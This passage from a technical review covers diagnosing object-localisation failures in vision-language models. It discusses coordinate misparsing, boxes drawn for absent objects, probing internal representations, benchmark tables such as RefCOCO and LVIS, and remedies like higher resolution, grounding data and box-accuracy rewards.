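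The answer format also affects the comparison of attention heads in the COCO study. A head can look specific to localisation because it helps prepare a numerical answer. If researchers asked for the class as a number and the position as a word, some differences between the lists of classification and localisation heads might disappear or even reverse.

There are two reasons to think format is not the whole explanation. First, Schaumlöffel and colleagues patch heads only at the prompt tokens, so heads that act only while the model writes the digits should not get a high MF. Second, when Salazar and colleagues required one-word answers for both tasks, the routes still differed for photographs. However, that comparison also involved different prompts and pictures, and the routes in Qwen3-VL-4B were the same for shapes.

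How the digits are scored may also matter. In "0.25", the 2 places the dog's left edge within a tenth of the picture's width, and the 5 narrows it to a hundredth. Perplexity weights both digits equally, so a head that only helps with the fine adjustment can count as much as one that finds the dog. If Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept the probability of each token, they could calculate the MF separately for the first and second decimal digits without running new interventions. If the first-digit heads overlapped with the classification heads much more than the second-digit heads did, part of the apparent separation between the tasks would come from the precision a box requires.

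## Diagnosing why a model fails to locate an object

A model can give the wrong box for a dog because it never recognised the dog, or because it found the dog but then wrote the wrong coordinates. A correct box can also score zero if the scoring program parses it incorrectly. These failures need different fixes, and we can't tell them apart from the localisation score alone.

The table lists six failures in a practical order for testing, starting with the two that can be mistaken for the others. A box looks misplaced if its coordinates are misread, and a model that draws a box regardless of the request will sometimes appear to have found the dog.

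| Failure | Cheapest behavioural test | Internal test that would confirm it | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or misread reply | Read the raw replies and rescore them with other scales and coordinate orders | Allow only tokens that fit the expected format, and check whether the model then writes the right box | The replies fit the format, and no rescoring raises the IoU |
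| Box for an absent object | Ask for the box in a copy without the object | Ablate the image tokens inside the false box and check whether the box moves | The model says that the object is absent |
| Object not recognised | Ask what the object is, in the whole picture and in an enlarged crop | Look for evidence of the object in its image tokens and find none | The model names the object in the original but not in the copy without it |
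| Recognised but misplaced | Ask which side of the picture the object is on | Predict the position from the model's internal vectors and get the same wrong place | The centre of the predicted box is close to the true centre |
| Right place, wrong extent | Move the predicted box onto the true centre and recalculate the IoU | Predict the four edges from the internal vectors and get the same wrong size | The IoU rises to nearly 1 after the move |
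| Position available, wrong coordinates | Ask for the position in words, or offer several drawn boxes to choose from | Predict the right box from the internal vectors when the written box is wrong | The words, the choices and the prediction all fail on the same pictures as the written box |

The behavioural tests need only the model's replies, so they work on any model, but the internal tests need open weights. For closed models, a researcher can usually say which step looks faulty but can't confirm it.

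### Misread boxes and boxes for absent objects

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on skills a robot would need, including drawing boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean IoU of 0.007 for ordinary objects. Zhu and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 0.607 on RefCOCO for a model of the same name. The pictures and requests differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues used a parser suited to each model's format, so the near-zero score in *BEAR* may well come from the scorer misreading the coordinates.

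It is easy to read coordinates on the wrong scale. If the photograph of the dog is 640 pixels wide and high, the correct box in pixels is [160, 160, 480, 480]. A scorer built for coordinates from 0 to 1,000 would convert this to [0.16, 0.16, 0.48, 0.48]. The IoU with the true box is then only 0.18, and the model seems to have drawn the box too small and too far up and to the left. Dividing by 640 instead raises the IoU to 1.

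A large gap between how well a model points and how well it draws boxes is another warning sign. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3-8B pointed to the right ordinary object about equally often (55.0% and 52.7% of the time), but the mean IoU of their boxes was 0.144 for Gemini and 0.369 for InternVL3-8B. Gemini may be worse at judging an object's extent, or the scorer may have read its four box coordinates in the wrong order.

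A researcher can measure how often a model draws boxes for absent objects by reusing the inpainted copies, in which the object has been removed, and telling the model that it may answer "none". RefCOCO cannot reveal this failure, because every description in it refers to something in the picture. The inpainted copies can also reveal when a correct box was a lucky guess.

The position of a false box can suggest its cause. If the box is in the middle of the picture whatever the request, the model may have learned that objects in photographs are usually there. A box around a similar object suggests a partial match. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, found an example of partial matching in a CLIP encoder. They gave it a picture of a red square and a green circle with the caption "a green square", and mapped the regions that contributed most to the match.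 The map highlighted both shapes. The example involves only one picture and an encoder without a language model, but it is a good reason to include lookalikes in the test for absent objects.

### Objects that the model does not recognise

If a model cannot name the dog in the whole picture but can name it in an enlarged crop, the dog was probably too small. In tests by Rizzoli and colleagues, halving an object's width and height usually lowered accuracy. But a crop also changes the object's position, which can also affect naming. LLaVA-NeXT 13B identified the shape of 83% and 90% of objects in the two top corners, and of nearly all objects in the lower part of the picture. A researcher should therefore also move the object without enlarging it.

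The internal test checks whether the image tokens contain evidence of the object. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) apply the language model's output weights to each image token in each layer to rank every word in the vocabulary. They score how far the object's name ranks above competing words, then train a simple classifier on these scores to distinguish the region inside the object's box from the region outside it. If the dog's tokens pass this test in a picture where the model fails to name the dog, the vision encoder has supplied the evidence and the failure arises after the encoder.

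They combined this test with a similar one for attributes and applied the combined test to wrong answers about colour, material and shape. Evidence for the right answer was present in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

The classifier can miss evidence or be right by accident, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculate a lower bound. Let *m* be the share of errors in which the classifier finds no evidence, and *m*blur the same share after blurring or partly covering the object. Then

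share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − *m* ÷ *m*blur

If *m* is 0.16 and *m*blur is 0.70, the share is at least 0.77. This bound assumes that the classifier outputs "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is blurred. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These figures are for attributes. The share could be quite different for boxes, which require precise edges as well as the right object.

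If the evidence is missing, comparing probes at different stages of the model can show where it disappears. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's replies with probes trained on the outputs of the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. If a probe can identify the dog from the encoder's output but not from the projector's, the information was probably lost in the projector.

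However, a successful probe in a middle layer may reflect a normal stage of processing rather than a fault. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three VLMs on 12 benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the right answer from middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. To diagnose a failure, a researcher should therefore compare the same layers when the model gets a picture right and when it gets one wrong.

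Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures step by step and found that a substantial share of answers never changed and were still counted as correct. The same check is useful before concluding that a model recognises the dog. If it still answers "dog" when the picture is too blurred to make out, it is probably guessing.

### Wrong place, wrong extent or wrong digits

Once the model has recognised the dog, a calculation can separate errors in the predicted box's position from errors in its size. The researcher moves the box so that its centre matches the true box's centre, keeps its width and height the same, and recalculates the IoU.

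| Predicted box | Original IoU | IoU after moving the box | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.375, 0.25, 0.875, 0.75] | 0.60 | 1.00 | Place |
| [0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75] | 0.50 | 0.50 | Extent |

The second box covers only the left half of the dog. Its centre is off only because its right edge falls short. Many real boxes will have both errors, and the two IoUs show how much each contributes.

When a model draws a box in the wrong place, asking it for the object's position in words gives a first but inconclusive indication of the cause. For example, a model might draw a box on the left when the dog is on the right. If it also answers "left", it has probably misjudged the position. If it answers "right", the position is available to it and the problem is more likely in the coordinates.

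Position words can be ambiguous. With the three animals from COCO photographs, Rizzoli and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL 7B named the animal in 97% of scenes but chose the correct position out of nine in only 52%. They also asked people to locate a yellow star in the same 9 × 9 grid, and people agreed with the official answer only 73% of the time. One reason is that people tended to use "center" for just the middle column, while the researchers counted the middle three. Some of the models' errors may likewise be disagreements about where "left" ends, so the test is fairer when objects are well away from the dividing lines.

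More precise positions can be much harder for models to identify. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking pictures of fifteen 15 × 15 grids and asked which cells were filled. Each grid appeared in two versions, one with "#" for filled cells and "." for empty ones, and one with black squares on a white background. Three of the grids also had a version with black and white squares containing a small "1" or "0". The table gives F1, which combines the share of marked cells that were filled with the share of filled cells that the model marked.

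| Model | Symbols (%) | Squares (%) | Squares with digits, three grids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 85.7 |

The scores for squares are close to useless. An average grid had 60 filled cells out of 225, and Claude marked about 45. Marking 45 cells at random would give an F1 of about 23%, not far below Claude's 29.6%. Gemini classified 73.3% of cells correctly, but an empty grid would score the same. The models also failed in different ways. Claude marked too few cells, ChatGPT marked too many, and Gemini filled the denser grids with repeated L-shapes that were not in the picture.

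Difficulty writing a long answer cannot explain the gap, because both versions require the same 225 symbols. Missing gridlines do not explain it either, at least for Claude, whose F1 was still only 32.6% with gridlines. Levental suggests that the models locate things well when they can read them as text. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) similarly argues that VLMs use visual information much better when they can attach a word to it.

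The digits inside the squares support this for Claude and Gemini. The paper's figures show that ChatGPT improved with them on all three grids, from roughly 44%, 30% and 30% to 59.6%, 51.5% and 48.4%, although Levental says they made it worse. ChatGPT's gain was smaller than the other two models', which suggests that labels help some models more than others.

It is unclear how far this result applies to named objects such as dogs, because the test used anonymous black squares. Each condition was also tried only once, through the companies' websites, and newer models have since replaced the three tested. Because the weights are closed, researchers cannot check where in the models the positions go wrong. They could ask the models for a list of filled cells, such as "(2, 4), (3, 5)", which Levental proposes but did not test. If the models did well on the list, the problem would lie in drawing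 the whole grid, not in seeing the squares.

With an open model, a researcher can test whether the model encodes an object's position even when it writes the wrong coordinates. The researcher takes pictures for which the model writes a good box and trains a probe to predict the box's four edges from the vector of the last prompt token. The researcher then applies the probe to pictures for which the model writes a bad box. If the probe locates the object correctly in these pictures, the model had encoded the position but failed to write it. This may be true of LLaVA-1.5, whose attention maps gave far better boxes than its text did.

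The probe needs a control, because a probe that had only learned where objects usually appear would often be roughly right. The control is to test it on copies of the images with the dog removed, where it should do much worse.

### A worked example with 100 pictures

A researcher may want to know whether failures to name an object and failures to locate it go together. Suppose a model tries both tasks on 100 pictures, each with one target object, and gives these invented results:

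| | Correct box | Wrong box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong name | 5 | 15 | 20 |

When the model names the object, its box is correct in 60 of 80 cases (75%), compared with 5 of 20 (25%) when it does not. Small objects are harder both to name and to locate, which alone could produce this difference, so the result does not establish that the two tasks share a circuit.

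To check, the researcher divides the pictures by object size. Suppose 60 objects are large and 40 are small. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| Possibility | Size | Correct boxes when named | Correct boxes when not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size explains the link | Large | 55 of 60 (92%) | No such pictures |
| Size explains the link | Small | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
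| Size does not explain it | Large | 36 of 48 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Size does not explain it | Small | 24 of 32 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

If object size explains the link between naming and locating, the model is no more likely to draw a correct box around a small object it named than around one it didn't. The overall difference then arises because every object the model failed to name was small. If size doesn't explain the link, the gap between 75% and 25% is just as large within each size group.

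A gap that survives this check could still arise without shared circuitry, because blur, unusual angles and other objects in front of the target can cause both failures. The gap could also be absent even if both tasks depend on the same early stage. If that stage worked in all 100 pictures, the failures would come only from later steps and might well be unrelated. Removing heads or tokens and testing both tasks is a much more direct test of shared circuitry.

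The groups are also small. With 5 correct boxes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 47%, and with 2 out of 8 it is roughly 7% to 59%. A real study would need several hundred pictures, chosen so that each size group includes enough naming failures.

The four groups still help the researcher decide what to test next. For the 20 pictures with only a correct name, the researcher should rule out misread replies, then compare place and extent. For the 15 with neither, testing enlarged crops is a good first step. The 5 with only a correct box should be checked closely, because the boxes might be lucky guesses at the middle of the picture, or the model might have written "husky" where the scorer expected "dog". If neither explanation holds, the model can sometimes locate an object that it cannot name, at least when the prompt supplies the name.

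### Which failures persist in current models

Current models still miss objects, particularly rarer ones. *GroundingPI* (2026) compares how well models point to every object of a requested kind. The table shows recall, the share of objects that receive a correct point, and precision, the share of points that are correct. LVIS labels many more kinds of object than COCO does, including many rare ones.

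| Model | COCO recall (%) | COCO precision (%) | LVIS recall (%) | LVIS precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.6 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.9 | 72.6 | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.9 | 66.8 | 52.3 | 61.4 |
| Rex-Omni | 77.8 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 78.1 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has the highest recall on both COCO and LVIS, but it still misses about a quarter of the objects in LVIS. Rex-Omni, a small model specialised in locating objects, has the highest COCO precision in the table. Every model's recall is 11 to 14 points lower on LVIS than on COCO, while precision changes much less and rises slightly for two models. The extra errors on LVIS therefore seem to be mostly missed objects rather than misplaced points. We can't tell from the scores whether the models failed to recognise those objects or stopped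 listing objects too early.

Measuring an object's extent requires boxes, because points don't show it. The table gives RefCOCO results from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Hi-R1 themselves from Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Model | Correct at IoU 0.5 (%) | Correct at IoU 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.4 | 8.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 91.6 | 28.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 88.5 | 32.9 |
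| Hi-R1 | 93.1 | 33.4 |

The best models in this comparison nearly always find roughly the right region, but only about a third of their boxes reach an IoU of 0.95. Size alone helps little, since GLM-4.1V-9B does far better than a Qwen model eight times as large.

An IoU of 0.95 may be too much to require, though. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, people had a mean IoU of 0.830 for ordinary objects, perhaps because they placed the objects' edges differently from the labels. GPT-5 scored 0.411 on the same kind of question, so it could have improved a lot without getting the edges exactly right. The comparison should be repeated with newer models, and it may again include some errors from misread formats.

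High averages can also hide failures on small objects. In the size comparison by Zhu and colleagues, only 375 of the 30,969 objects covered less than 5% of the picture. Hi-R1 located 67.5% of these correctly at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 14.7% at 0.9. Part of the drop is geometric. Moving every edge of the true box by a thousandth of the picture's width or height lowers the IoU by 2.0% for small objects and 0.9% for large ones, which cover more than 10% of the picture.

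Very small objects remain difficult for specialised models too. *GroundAnything* (2026), which presents a model for locating objects, reports a pointing score of 77.1 on crowded pictures and 57.9 on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs.

### Choosing a remedy

Researchers have tested several of the obvious remedies, but not all of them on boxes.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
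| Small object not recognised | Higher resolution | Tested for naming and position in words |
| No evidence of the object in its tokens | Better visual features | Tested in a vision encoder without a language model |
| Evidence present but unused | More attention to the object | Tested for attributes |
| Wrong place or extent | More grounding data, or a reward for accurate boxes | Tested for boxes |
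| Wrong or unreadable coordinates | A different output format | Tested for boxes |
| Weak localisation heads | Training selected heads | Proposed |

Higher resolution helps up to a point. Rizzoli and colleagues found that VLMs were more accurate on 672 × 672 pixel images than on 336 × 336 ones. Increasing the resolution further to 1,344 × 1,344 did not significantly improve accuracy on simple shapes, but Qwen2-VL continued to improve on the animals from COCO. More pixels also mean more image tokens and more computation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest varying the number of enlarged tiles with the task, since InternVL's tiles help most with small objects, but did not build such a system.

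Better visual features may matter less than CLIP's weaknesses suggest. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) finds that the language model can enrich CLIP's visual features. The results of Rizzoli and colleagues fit this finding. CLIP alone chose the correct position out of nine for 15% of the COCO animals, barely above the 11% expected from guessing, while the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which use CLIP as their encoder, scored 37% and 51%. Before replacing an encoder, a researcher should therefore check whether the information needed to locate the object is still missing after several layers of the language model.

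Yoshihashi, Kada and colleagues (2026), in *What-Where Transformer*, propose a vision encoder that represents what an object is separately from where it is. After training on class labels alone, a small version outlined objects better than a standard encoder that uses similar computation (49.1% against 35.9% on a segmentation score). It classified pictures slightly less accurately (71.3% against 72.2%), and the gap grew to 3.8 points for a larger version. The tests did not include a VLM, so it is unknown whether the separate position information would remain usable after a projector and help a language model write box coordinates.

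If the evidence is present but unused, more attention to the object may help. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, which corrected errors at twice the rate when they had found evidence as when they had not. This result supports the diagnosis, but the method is not a practical way to locate objects because the researcher must already know where the object is.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that more grounding data helps when a model finds an object but gets its extent wrong. They trained one model on 30,000 examples and another on 80,000, then gave both a second stage of training that rewarded accurate boxes. At an IoU of 0.5, the models scored 93.0% and 93.1%, so the additional examples made almost no difference to whether the model found roughly the right region. At 0.95, the score rose from 6.5% with 30,000 examples to 33.4% with 80,000,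 because the additional examples taught the model to place the edges precisely.

The choice of reward also affected accuracy. With a reward based only on IoU, accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 79.0% to 89.0%, but accuracy at 0.95 fell from 31.7% to 30.3%. Zhu and colleagues then added rewards for each box edge that came within 5%, 1% and 0.3% of the right position, and bonuses for a high IoU. This raised the two scores to 93.1% and 33.4%. For small objects, accuracy at 0.95 rose only from 1.07% to 1.30%.

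Writing three tokens per coordinate instead of one also helped the two newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested. At an IoU of 0.95, the gain was 9.0 points for Qwen3-VL-2B but only 2.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B, so a new format may be less worthwhile for a model that already writes coordinates well. Changing the format also requires retraining, so correcting the parser, which takes almost no work, should come first.

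Another option is to let a separate program find the object. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools that included the detector Grounding DINO, and its average score across all the robot skills rose by 9.1 points. Pointing and drawing boxes were among the skills that improved most. This can be sensible in practice, but it doesn't repair the model's own localisation.

None of these remedies specifically addresses boxes drawn for absent objects. An obvious thing to try is adding training examples whose correct answer is "none", including some that contain lookalikes. Without lookalikes, the model might learn to answer "none" only when nothing in the picture resembles the requested object.

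Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the attention heads that matter for localisation, or training the model's attention to focus on the right object, but these are still only proposals. To test fairly whether the choice of heads matters, a researcher could train the localisation-critical heads in one copy of the model and the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers in another, using the same data. If both copies improved equally, the benefit would come from the data, not the choice of heads. The researcher should also retest naming, since it depends on some of the same heads.
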